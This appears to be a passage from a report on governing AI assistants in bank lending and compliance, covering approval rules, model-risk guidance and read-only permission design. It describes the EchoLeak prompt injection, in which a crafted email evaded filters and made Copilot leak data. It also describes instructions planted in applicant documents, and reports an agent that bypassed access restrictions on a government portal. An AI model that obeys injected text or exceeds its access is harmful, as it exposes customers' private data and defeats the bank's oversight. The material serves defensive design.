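US rules set a deadline for filing a suspicious activity report but let the bank choose who approves it. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting facts that could justify a report, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It must keep a copy and the supporting documents for five years. The bank must also appoint someone to manage its day-to-day compliance with anti-money-laundering law. This person or their team usually approves the filing, but the bank remains legally responsible for it.

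Under UK law, bank staff report suspicions of money laundering to a nominated officer appointed by the bank, often called the money laundering reporting officer. The officer must consider each report alongside other relevant information the bank holds and decide whether it amounts to knowledge or suspicion of money laundering. If it does, or if there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, the officer must report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. Failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The officer can use an AI system to draft the analysis but must make the decision personally.

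The officer considers only the suspicions that reach them, so alerts that an agent closes on its own pose the same problem as the unflagged loan files. In the US, the Treasury and the banking agencies clarified in October 2025 that a bank need not document a decision not to file. A bank that lets AI close alerts should document these decisions anyway, so that it can later check what the agent missed.

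A bank generally can't tell the customer about a report. If the loan assistant can read files that mention one, it may repeat the information in a draft refusal letter. The officer who checks the letters has to look for this, but may not realise why a phrase is a problem if they see only the letter. Blocking the assistant's access to these files is more reliable than depending on that check.

### Certified financial statements

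Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that reports to the SEC have had to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. They must sign the certification themselves, not through a power of attorney. The company files the certifications with the report and keeps the signed originals, or an equivalent electronic record, for five years. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not comply faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

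Because no chief executive can trace every number in an annual report to its source, the two officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls and have evaluated whether those controls work. Many companies support this with sub-certifications, in which the head of each unit confirms that unit's figures to the finance department, so the officers' final approval depends on approvals lower down.

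An AI system that drafts part of the accounts can break this chain without changing anything at the top. Suppose an assistant at the invented bank now drafts the note on loan losses, which the head of lending used to write. The head of lending reads the draft, finds it plausible and signs the sub-certification. The chief financial officer sees the same signature as last year but can infer much less from it. The company would have to ask the head of lending to confirm which figures they checked and where they checked them.

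US banks also file a quarterly financial report, the Call Report, with their regulators. The chief financial officer signs it, and directors attest that it is correct. A national bank needs at least three directors to do this, and a state bank outside the Federal Reserve System needs at least two. No other output in this section requires sign-off from so many named people, though directors who rely on the finance department's word add little scrutiny.

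### US guidance on AI itself

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, an annual publication on risks it sees at brokerages, suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an AI agent, how to track what the agent does and how to limit it. According to Ruppert, the risks it describes include agents acting without human approval, exceeding the authority the user meant to give them, lacking the specialist knowledge for a task, and reasoning through so many steps that nobody can trace the result.

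Those last two risks affect decision support as much as execution. A principal who approves a market commentary can judge whether its claims are fair, but may not be able to trace a figure that an agent produced in 12 steps across four databases. The report does not prescribe a remedy. Ruppert adds that his observations about agents create no new requirements and that FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral. Rules 2210 and 3110 therefore still set the binding duties for an AI-drafted advertisement.

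The main US guidance for banks on quantitative models was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also replaces a separate statement on models for detecting money laundering. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but says that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

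SR 26-2 leaves out most of the invented bank's pipeline. It does not apply to the loan assistant, which is generative. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory. That excludes simple arithmetic, such as dividing debt payments by income, and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The engineer's automatic refusal at 40% would probably count as a fixed rule. If the bank added a statistical model that estimated each applicant's chance of default, the guidance would cover it. A bank that relied on SR 26-2 to identify its risks might test the default model carefully but not check the ratio it uses to refuse applicants.

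Some ideas in the guidance are useful outside its scope. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies judge how material a model is by how much the bank's decisions depend on it and what the bank uses it for. They also describe "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. A loan officer has the expertise to question the assistant's assessment of a trader's business, but may not have the standing to get the assistant changed after finding the same mistake in 30 files.

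But SR 26-2 concerns approval of a model, not its outputs. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, then monitor its results. Validation might show that an assistant lists debts correctly in 98% of past files. At that rate, about 40 of the month's 2,000 files would contain errors, but the bank would not know which ones. It therefore needs both to test the assistant before use and to have officers review the files afterwards.

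The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would collect views without imposing duties, so it would not settle what controls a bank needs. In the meantime, a bank can't treat the exclusion as permission to use a loan assistant without review, because Regulation B still applies to every refusal.

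### Singapore's guidelines and low-impact tools

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further than the US agencies. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider this when assessing a firm's risk.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Sections 3 and 4 cover the responsibilities of boards and senior managers, and the systems for identifying AI and assessing its risks. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that the second stage includes human oversight, testing, data management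 and cybersecurity. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives the same two dates, though one newspaper puts the second a day later.

The amount of control depends on what could go wrong. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential client information, are enough if poor performance by the AI is unlikely to materially harm the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. These low-risk uses include proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls, partly because an error or bias can unfairly deny someone a loan or cover.

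Light treatment for low-impact tools was one of the industry's main demands. When the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) published the draft guidelines, it promised that firms could apply them in proportion to their size, activities and risks. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 members, including banks and asset managers, thought the draft fell short of this promise. In its response of 30 January, it argued that the scope was so broad that an internal tool for spotting anomalies might need full AI governance.

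ASIFMA complained partly about ambiguity in the draft, which already had a lighter tier for AI that was not integrated into a firm's business processes. An annex suggested that basic policies would be enough for this tier, but a footnote implied that controls over the whole life of the system might still apply. ASIFMA also objected to sorting tools by whether they were part of a business process, since some integrated tools only extract or label data. It wanted the controls to depend on how a firm used a tool, how much the firm relied on it and what would happen if it failed.

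The final test, as reported, is based on the consequences of poor performance, which is close to what ASIFMA asked for. MAS also dropped the proposed requirement for a dedicated committee at firms with material AI risk, provided that their existing structures give adequate oversight. The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition period. ASIFMA suggested phasing in the more difficult parts, and MAS adopted a two-stage start. Other respondents had raised some of the same points, so the changes can't all be credited to ASIFMA's letter.

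MAS did not accept all of ASIFMA's requests. ASIFMA had warned that a register of every AI use would be an "immense operational burden", and asked for more time to build it. In the final guidelines, MAS still expects firms to have an inventory, and it is due in the first stage. According to The Straits Times, the inventory includes approved uses, training data and the people accountable. Most ASIFMA members had also wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm buys, and not AI that a supplier uses to provide some other service. MAS instead holds firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties operate.

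ASIFMA asked for more guidance on how risks grow as one AI agent passes work to another. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents. Any resulting guidance may help banks that use one agent to extract the figures and another to write the assessment.

The industry's objection was reasonable and narrow. ASIFMA accepted that AI which influences client decisions or regulated activities should be clearly in scope. On either view, an assistant needs strong controls when it recommends refusing loans, but not when it summarises a team meeting.

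However, the exemption is safe only while the output is used for the same purpose. Suppose a trader tells her relationship manager that she has just borrowed £10,000 from her brother, and the AI assistant's summary of the meeting leaves this out. The omission does little harm while the summary stays in the manager's notes. But if someone later copies it into the trader's loan file, a loan officer may rely on it, and the bank will then have used a tool with only basic controls in a credit decision. A firm could prevent this by labelling such summaries as unchecked and requiring officers to confirm any fact they take from them.

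A firm can't use one country's low-impact category everywhere. Under the MAS guidelines, a firm that uses AI to design marketing materials may need only basic policies. But in the US, a principal must approve a brochure before a brokerage sends it to more than 25 retail investors. The two rules are compatible, because the first covers the risk of using the AI tool and the second covers what the firm tells investors. An international firm that labelled the tool "low impact, no review" in its global inventory would wrongly tell its US staff that the brochure needs no approval.

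### Approvers and timing for each output

In the table, "guidance" marks the entries that are not binding rules.

| Output | Rule | Approver | Timing | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of consumer or small-business credit, US | Regulation B | The lender chooses; a person need not approve | Notice within 30 days of a complete application | Application, information used and notice, for 25 months (12 for most business credit) |
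| Assessment of an individual's creditworthiness, EU | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | Trained people with authority to override; they need not approve each output | Oversight during use | System logs, for at least six months |
| Communication to more than 25 retail investors in 30 days, US | FINRA Rule 2210 | Registered principal | Before use, with limited exceptions | Text, dates of use, approver and approval date, for at least three years |
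| Correspondence with 25 or fewer retail investors, US | FINRA Rules 2210 and 3110 | Registered principal, who may delegate the reading | Review can follow sending | Reviewer, message, date and action on significant problems |
| Communication to institutional investors only, US | FINRA Rule 2210 | Registered principal, under the firm's own procedures | Before or after use | Evidence that staff received training and follow the procedures |
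| Equity research report, US | FINRA Rules 2210 and 2241; Regulation AC | Principal or supervisory analyst, never an investment banker; the analyst certifies the views | Before publication | Approval record and the analyst's certification |
| Suspicious-activity report, US | Bank Secrecy Act rules | The bank chooses | Within 30 days of detection, or 60 without a suspect | Report and supporting documents, for five years |
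| Suspicious-activity report, UK | Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 and money-laundering regulations | Nominated officer | Before filing, which must follow as soon as practicable | The officer's reasons, as good practice |
| Annual or quarterly report of an SEC-reporting company | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Before filing | Signed certifications, for five years |
| Output of generative AI at a US bank | Outside SR 26-2 (guidance) | The bank chooses, unless another rule applies | The bank chooses | The bank chooses |
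| High-impact AI output, such as a credit recommendation, Singapore | MAS guidelines (guidance) | The firm chooses, in proportion to the risk | Human oversight in place by 7 October 2028 | Entry in the AI inventory, from 7 October 2027 |
| Low-impact AI output, such as an internal meeting summary, Singapore | MAS guidelines (guidance) | Basic policies are enough | No set review point | Basic policies on AI use |

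## What read-only access prevents and what it does not

A bank that requires an officer's approval before a decision enters the loan system also has to make sure that the assistant can't enter the decision itself. Read-only access does this by preventing the assistant from changing any records, so a mistake in its reasoning can't directly alter a balance, approve a loan or pay one out. It is also fairly easy to set up, because the bank can use the same kind of access controls it already has for staff. But the assistant can still leak what it reads or give bad advice based on it.

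### Where the restriction sits

Suppose the assistant needs six months of payment records from one applicant's account. Its request passes through several pieces of software, and the bank can restrict each of them.

The most dependable way to restrict the assistant is through database permissions. An administrator assigns these to a role, and the assistant connects under that role. If the role can select rows but not insert, update or delete them, the database rejects any command that would change a row, whatever led the assistant to send it. The administrator can also limit the role to certain columns, or to the rows for the application the assistant is working on.

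Other systems, such as a document store or a credit agency's service, often use access tokens, which are strings of characters that software sends with each request. The service checks which actions, or scopes, the token covers, so a token for reading statements does not let the assistant upload them. Tokens can also expire after a few minutes, which limits the damage if someone steals one.

The tool list determines which functions the model can choose from. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and software. *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's July specification, allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. An assistant with no "save decision" tool cannot save a decision by picking the wrong tool. The server must still check each request, because leaving a tool off the list does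 not stop a request that names it directly. A "run query" tool that accepts any database command will pass on deletions as well as searches, and then only the database role can stop a deletion.

Network limits control where the assistant's software can connect. If the bank allows connections only to the database, the credit agency and the model, the assistant cannot upload a file to an outside website. Read-only database permissions do not prevent this, since sending a copy elsewhere leaves the original record unchanged.

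### Instructions and labels

A bank could instead tell the assistant in its prompt never to change a record. The model will usually comply, but it processes the prompt along with everything else it reads, including documents from applicants. IMDA therefore recommends blocking a tool or limiting it to read access rather than instructing an agent not to misuse it. It adds that users tend to write prompts differently, while a system-level control can apply to everyone. IMDA does support model-based safeguards where fixed rules work badly, such as in detecting harmful content. Because a command either changes a record or doesn't, a fixed rule is suitable for controlling write access.

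MCP also lets a tool's maker attach a label, readOnlyHint, to indicate that the tool does not modify its environment. The software running the agent can then skip asking for confirmation. By default, a tool without labels counts as one that may make changes, including destructive ones. But Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* says that all such labels are hints that may not describe a tool accurately, and that software should never decide whether to use a tool based on labels from an untrusted server.

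Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the Model Context Protocol, asked during its design how software could use a label it couldn't trust. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a partial answer in a March post. If a company runs its own servers, it can use their tool labels to set policy, such as requiring approval for destructive tools. Labels from an unknown server are informational at best, because its operator can mark a tool as read-only and still have it delete files. For anything that needs a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment.

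A label can also be wrong by accident. Suppose a supplier labels its document tool read-only, then releases a version that stamps each file as "reviewed" and forgets to update the label. If the bank relied on the label, the assistant would stamp files without anyone confirming the change. If the bank had limited the token to reading, the document store would reject the stamp and the error would show up in its logs.

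### The same line in payment law

European payment law has distinguished reading account data from initiating payments since the second Payment Services Directive of 2015. An account information service shows customers data from payment accounts they hold with other providers. A payment initiation service places a payment order from such an account at the customer's request. A firm that offers only account information can register instead of obtaining full authorisation and needs no minimum capital, while a payment initiation firm needs authorisation and at least €50,000 in capital.

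Even under the lighter regime, a firm needs the customer's explicit consent, may access only the accounts the customer has designated, and may use the data only for the service the customer asked for. The UK adopted the same split in 2017 and has kept it. Under its Open Banking standard, a token for account information has a different scope from one for payments, and the customer's consent covers particular kinds of data.

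In November 2025 the Council of the EU and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to replace the 2015 directive with a new directive and a regulation, which keep the two services separate. The main new rules apply only after a transition period, so the 2015 framework still governs both services in October 2026.

If the invented bank checked traders' income by reading their accounts at other banks, it would use an account-information token. The assistant could not use that token to start a payment, but it could expose months of a trader's spending. Payment law sensibly sets lighter rules for reading than for paying, and requires consent to read specific data for a stated purpose. A bank can set its assistant's permissions in the same way.

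### Confidential data leaving the bank

In June 2025, security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assistant could draw on a company's emails, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that a single crafted email from an outsider could make Copilot send confidential data out of the company. No employee had to click anything, and the attack did not require changing any company records.

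The failed safeguards included a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a filter meant to remove links from Copilot's output. Both depended on recognising dangerous text, which an attacker can keep rewording until it gets through. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that Microsoft had fixed it, and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

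Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, connects the flaw to what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Any assistant with all three is at risk. Model Context Protocol adds that users often combine tools from several servers in one session, so the danger depends on the whole session and can't be judged from the label on one tool.

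The loan assistant always has access to private data, and every application includes documents from the applicant, any of which could contain planted text. Model Context Protocol describes a possible defence in which the software treats a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and applies stricter approval rules from then on. In lending, those stricter rules would apply in every session, so the bank would do better to block the channels through which the assistant could send data out.

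A system with read-only access can still send data out in ways that are easy to miss. Fetching a web page sends the page's address, including any text in it. Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval but by default needs approval for network requests. The program that shows a draft to the officer may also load images or links automatically, so the bank should turn that off. Limiting the system to approved network destinations can still leave a gap if one of them forwards requests elsewhere.

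The refusal letter can also carry confidential information out of the bank, and the bank can't block it because it has to send the letter. An applicant could plant instructions for the assistant to quote the internal notes on their file in the letter, and so learn how the bank checks for fraud. Drafting the letter from the officer's recorded reasons helps here too, but only if the assistant writes it in a separate session with no access to the file.

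The bank can also give the assistant less to leak. In another of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, keeps salaries and bank details in a protected environment. Its payroll agent receives only reference numbers and the general reason for any problem. A loan assistant needs more detail because it must see a trader's income to assess it. But it doesn't need her name or account number to calculate a debt ratio, so the bank can remove both before the model reads the file.

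### Prompt injection in a recommendation

Blocking outbound channels does not stop planted text, such as the line in white type on a bank statement, from corrupting a recommendation. Splitting the work into separate steps helps. One step reads the applicant's documents and can return only dates, amounts and categories. Ordinary software computes the ratio, and another step writes the assessment from these figures without seeing the documents. IMDA recommends structured fields of this kind for messages between agents, because free text leaves more room for stray instructions. However, the assessment also misses legitimate explanations, such as a trader's covering letter about a month of illness, so the officer has to read those in the original.

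Structured fields can still contain false figures. Suppose planted text makes the first step report monthly income of £4,000 when the statement shows £3,000. The bank can catch this with arithmetic. If the account opened the month at £2,100 and £2,700 went out, income of £4,000 would give a closing balance of £3,400, but the statement shows £2,400, which matches income of £3,000. But a forged statement can also add up, so the bank should also compare the figures with data it obtains directly from the applicant's other bank or from a credit agency.

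Software can also compare the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page. An officer who sees a difference before reading the draft has a reason to check the original. The difference does not prove fraud, because scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of machine-readable text.

### Reads across an information barrier

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics portal and opened non-public files. Reading those files was itself a breach, though TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

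Reading data can be a breach even if the data never leaves the financial firm. An information barrier keeps confidential information in one part of a firm from reaching another, for instance so that bankers advising on a takeover don't tip off the firm's traders. US law requires brokerages to maintain and enforce written policies designed to prevent the misuse of such information.

Suppose a sole trader who fits kitchens applies to a bank for a loan. She earns most of her income from one building company, which is also a client of the bank's corporate arm. The corporate arm's files show that the company plans to stop work next month. If the assistant can search all the bank's documents, it may find the plan and recommend refusing her loan. The assistant may well be right about her income, but the bank has now used a client's confidential plan to assess someone else's loan application, and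 the officer who reads the reasons also learns of the plan. Deleting the reference to the plan from the draft would not fix this, because the recommendation would still depend on it.

The bank therefore has to filter documents before the assistant retrieves them. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If one assistant serves staff on both sides of a barrier, the bank has to apply the permissions of whoever is asking and keep a separate memory for each side. IMDA warns that current authentication systems have difficulty with agents that act for several people with different permissions. Two separate assistants may be simpler, as long as neither sends the other summaries of what it has read.

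An officer's permissions are often too broad for the assistant. The officer may be allowed to open any of the month's 2,000 applications, but the assistant works on one at a time. If the bank limits the assistant to the current file, text planted by one applicant can't make it retrieve another applicant's statements.

### Credentials that allow writing

A bank can describe an assistant as read-only in its policy and still give it credentials with write access. A developer might connect the assistant through an existing account that other software uses to update records. Or the assistant might work under the officer's login, which has permission to enter decisions.

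Hsu and colleagues use this mismatch as an example of a conflict that a Profile should expose. A Profile compiled from documents and settings records the mismatch, and testing at the next level of assurance shows what the agent can actually do. They would count a pilot of these tests as a success if it produced surprises, such as permissions broader than the policy allows. They do not yet have figures on how common such permissions are.

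The bank can run a simple version of the test by giving the assistant its own identity and setting up a copy of the loan system with the same permissions. A tester then uses the assistant's credentials to try to add, change and delete a record in the copy, and every attempt should fail. The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes the tools or permissions. It should also investigate any attempted write in the live system, because the attempt may be a harmless bug or the first sign of a planted instruction.

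IMDA notes that an agent that operates a computer through its screen can take any action that a person can take with a computer and browser. The bank can't make such an agent read-only by removing tools from a list, so it has to restrict the account the agent logs in with.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. The first agent may be read-only, but the system as a whole can move money, and a bank that tests each agent separately would not discover this.

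### Reads with side effects

Some requests that appear only to read data also change a record. When a UK lender checks a credit file before deciding on a loan, the check usually leaves a "hard search" on the file. Other lenders can see it, and several in a short time can lower the applicant's score. For quotations, lenders use soft searches, which other lenders can't see. If the assistant repeats a slow request for a hard search four times, it could damage a trader's credit record without changing anything in the bank's own systems.

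MCP's idempotentHint label marks tools that software can safely call again with the same inputs, but like readOnlyHint, it is only a hint. The bank can instead build the limit into the tool itself, so that it runs soft searches by default, allows one hard search per application, and returns the saved report to any later request.

In IMDA's case study, Tencent's coding assistant explains a proposed command that makes a compressed backup of a whole database. It describes the command as read-only because the original database does not change. But the command also creates a second copy of every record, which may have weaker protection. Tencent requires approval for commands of this type. The approver needs to know where the copy will go and who can open it, as well as whether the original is safe.

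An agent with read-only access can still send enough requests to overwhelm other systems, which IMDA lists among the harms an agent can cause. A cap on requests per minute prevents most of this.

### Memory and earlier drafts

An assistant that can't change the records it reads still has to save its drafts somewhere, and it may keep notes from one application to the next. Suppose it notes in March that a trader has a secure contract with the local council. The contract ends in June. When she asks for a higher limit in September, the assistant finds its note and reports the contract as current. The official records are all correct, but the bank is about to lend on the basis of a contract that has ended.

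Cyber Sierra, a Singapore compliance software company, had a similar problem with an agent that fills in security questionnaires. According to IMDA, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it drew on an old questionnaire based on documents that had since expired. The company changed the source material rather than the agent, adding version and expiry dates so that the system used only current documents.

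Memory can also make other failures last longer. If planted text gets into a saved note, it can affect applications from other people. IMDA considers access to sensitive data riskier when an agent can store that data across sessions. The loan assistant can probably do without memory between applications, because the facts it needs are in the records. It must save drafts, but the bank can mark them as unapproved and prevent later steps from reading them until an officer approves them. An approved assessment records only what the bank believed on a certain date, so a new application needs fresh figures.

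### Harm through the person who follows the advice

Read-only access stops the assistant from paying out a loan, but it doesn't restrict the officer who acts on the assistant's advice. The assistant can still put an account number in its draft, and the officer may copy that number into the payment form. If the number came from a tampered document, the money then goes to the wrong account, just as it would if the assistant could make payments.

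This becomes more likely as the bank makes drafts easier to act on. Suppose the loan system fills in the decision form from the draft and the officer only has to press "save". The assistant's database role has not changed, but nearly everything in the official record comes from its draft. The assistant is now much more like the one in Hsu and colleagues' example, which drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

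The bank can keep the most important fields separate from the draft. Payment details should come from a verified customer record, and the officer should enter the amount and the main reason for the decision by hand. If this takes 30 seconds per file, it adds about 17 hours a month for a bank that handles 2,000 applications a month. Entering these fields by hand makes the officer choose an amount and a reason for each file, which pressing "save" does not. The officer still needs to check the draft, because they could copy a wrong reason from it.

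### Whether reads need approval

Many systems let agents read without asking anyone. Tencent's coding assistant does this by default, and Model Context Protocol describes skipping confirmation as the typical use of readOnlyHint. Approving every read would be impractical. If the loan assistant made 12 reads per application, officers would receive 24,000 requests a month. At 30 seconds each, these would take 200 hours, nearly a third of the time needed to check the assessments themselves. A request to open a bank statement also gives the officer almost nothing to judge, so most officers would soon approve every request.

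Hsu and colleagues warn about sensitive data and want a Profile to record how sensitive the data is alongside the autonomy tier. Their table of action classes ranks reading low, but a footnote excludes data leaks and theft through cyber vulnerabilities, so the low rank does not mean that a leak is harmless. A leak is among the hardest failures to reverse, because the bank can't take the information back from whoever has seen it.

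There is more reason for caution in a bank than in software development, where Tencent's rule comes from, because the loan assistant routinely reads personal financial records, while a coding agent mostly reads source code. Even for coding agents, Tencent recommends stricter approval settings for projects with access to secrets or sensitive data.

The bank should have a named person approve the assistant's read permission instead of asking officers to approve individual reads, which would not make the records much safer. That person decides which data sources the assistant needs, for what purpose, and how much of each it can see. The assistant can then read within those limits without further approval. IMDA suggests human approval when an agent accesses a system outside the scope of its work. For the loan assistant, blocking the request is usually better, because an officer working through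 a file has little basis for deciding whether to widen the assistant's access.

The bank should also monitor how many files the assistant reads. The assistant handles roughly 100 applications a working day. If it opens the files of 500 applicants in an hour, software should suspend its access until someone finds out why, even if it had permission to open every file.

### Permissions for the loan assistant

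In the table, "blocked" means that the bank's systems prevent the action, whatever the prompt contains.

| Data or action | Permission | Enforcement | Remaining risk and countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form, statements and tax returns | Read, for the current application only | Database role limited to that application; read-only token for the document store | Planted text or false figures: reconcile balances and compare with independent data |
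| Applicant's accounts at other banks | Read, with the applicant's consent | Account-information token with no payment scope | Exposure of private spending: request only the dates and data types the assessment needs |
| Credit report | Read the saved report; soft search by default | Tool that allows one hard search per application | Outdated report: show its date in the draft |
| Lending policy | Read the current version | Document store that releases only the version in force | A wrong reading of the policy: link each claim to the clause |
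| Other applicants' files | Blocked | Database role | A fault in the role: test it after each change and investigate attempts |
| Corporate-arm files and suspicious-activity reports | Blocked | Separate credentials and search index | Summaries from other agents: no shared memory or messages across the barrier |
| Debt ratio | Compute | Ordinary software that accepts only numbers | Missing debts: compare the list with the credit report |
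| Draft assessment and recommendation | Write to a separate draft store | Token valid only for that store | Later steps treating a draft as fact: mark it unapproved until an officer approves it |
| Memory between applications | None | Software that clears the session after each file | Old facts in saved assessments: use fresh figures for each application |
| Decision in the loan system | Blocked | Read-only database role; no tool for saving decisions | Officer copying an error: enter the amount and main reason by hand |
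| Payments and payee details | Blocked | No payment tool or payment scope | Officer copying a false account number: use the verified customer record |
| Letter to the applicant | Draft from the officer's recorded reasons | Separate session with no access to the file | Wrong or confidential content: a person checks the letter before it goes out |
| Web and email | Blocked | List of approved network destinations | An approved service that forwards requests: review each service before adding it |

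## Writing the approval boundary down

Permissions can stop the loan assistant from entering a decision, but the bank also needs a written specification of what the officer who enters it should check first, which draft to rely on, and what to do with a file that has waited three days. The specification should be precise enough that two officers would apply it the same way and that software can enforce most of it.

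### What each field is for

The output class identifies what the boundary applies to. "Credit assessments" is too vague, because an engineer could reasonably think it excludes the debt ratio, which was the only figure the automatic refusal rule used. The bank should list both the draft and the figures inside it.

The bank lists permitted and prohibited uses because the same output can be harmless in one use and decide the outcome in another. A recommendation that helps an officer judge a loan could also help the marketing team choose whom to leave out of a mailing. The permitted list covers uses the bank has thought through, and the prohibited list covers uses that staff might be tempted to try. A use on neither list should wait until someone approves it.

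The specification identifies the approver by role, so that work doesn't stop when one officer goes on holiday, and the record later gives the person's name. The bank must also list who may not approve. This includes an officer who earns commission on the loan, because they have a reason to accept a generous assessment, and the person who configured the assistant, because they want to believe it works.

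The evidence field covers what the approver sees. For agents that need approval for every material action, Hsu and colleagues want the person to see the specific resource the action will affect. They also consider whether the screen shows the consequences. A loan officer, for example, would see the credit report next to the list of debts, and a notice that saving this decision will send a refusal letter.

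Triggers for senior review should be conditions that software can measure, such as loan size or a missing figure, not a label like "complex cases." The first officer's rejection of a recommendation should not be a trigger, because that would make rejecting more work than accepting, and officers would soon learn to accept.

If nobody responds in time, the system's safe default depends on the output. A payment system can deny the payment, because the money stays where it was. Denying a loan application is itself a decision, so a loan system should hold the file instead. But a US lender has 30 days to notify the applicant, so the file must reach another approver well before then.

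An approval should cover one exact version of the draft. Otherwise an officer might approve one version in the morning and save a different one in the afternoon. The bank can identify the approved version with a hash, a short string that software calculates from a file's contents and that changes if anyone alters a single character.

The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct what happened, including the facts, the version of the lending policy, the approver and any corrections. The bank needs this to explain a refusal, and later to judge whether officers are reviewing properly.

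Approval of a single draft should have an expiry date because a trader's finances change. The specification should have one too, so that somebody has to review it again. The Business Times reports that MAS expects firms to review their AI controls regularly. Expiry dates deal with gradual change, but a new model can suddenly make an approval out of date, so the bank also needs a list of changes that void an approval immediately.

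### The Profile's claim, symbol by symbol

Hsu and colleagues define the scope of an Agent Reliability Profile as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is a deployment, meaning a particular configuration of model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner at a given time. So the loan assistant in a test environment with read-only credentials is a different deployment from the same assistant running live with broader credentials. The table uses their example of an agent that triages financial-crime alerts.

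| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the alert agent | What would disprove the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier | T2: it works each alert from end to end, and an analyst approves before anything happens to the case | Approval logs that show reflexive acceptance |
| O | Operational design domain: the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Retail alerts about rapid movement of funds or about structuring (splitting transactions to avoid reporting limits) | The agent carries on with an alert outside this domain |
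| A⁺ | Permitted action classes | Read, compute, draft, recommend | Credentials that allow any other class |
| A⁻ | Prohibited action classes | Close a case, file a report, contact a customer, freeze an account | An attempted filing, closure or customer contact |
| C | Control envelope: the safeguards around the agent | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence | A control that exists on paper but not in the running system |

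The issued Profile adds four things to this scope:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with the source of each item. F is a set of floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good average results can't offset. The alert agent, for example, must not invent facts in a drafted narrative, and an obvious floor for the loan assistant is that it must never invent an income or a debt. V covers how long the claim lasts and what voids it, and I identifies the issuer, the subject and the method.

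The notation helps when a read-only policy is paired with a credential that can write. Let G be the set of action classes that the assistant's credentials allow. The claim about actions can hold only if G ⊆ A⁺, meaning that every class in G is also on the permitted list. If the credential can update customer records, G includes A5 (write internally) but A⁺ does not, so the claim fails even if the assistant has never used the permission.

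The Profile must show the conflict, and a named owner must resolve or accept it before signing. Letting the owner accept this conflict seems too lenient, because the bank relies on read-only access to justify lighter controls elsewhere. The bank should replace the credential first.

Hsu and colleagues also list changes that ordinarily void a Profile.

| Change | Example for the loan assistant |
|---|---|
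| Expansion into a new domain | The bank starts using it for limited companies |
| A higher-consequence action class | The assistant gains permission to write case notes |
| Removal of a critical control | The bank drops the comparison of debts with the credit report |
| New access or a new owner | The assistant can open mortgage files, or the head of lending leaves |
| New delegation paths between agents | A second agent starts writing assessments from the first agent's figures |
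| A change to the model or surrounding software that can alter tested behaviour | The supplier replaces the model, or an engineer rewrites the prompt |

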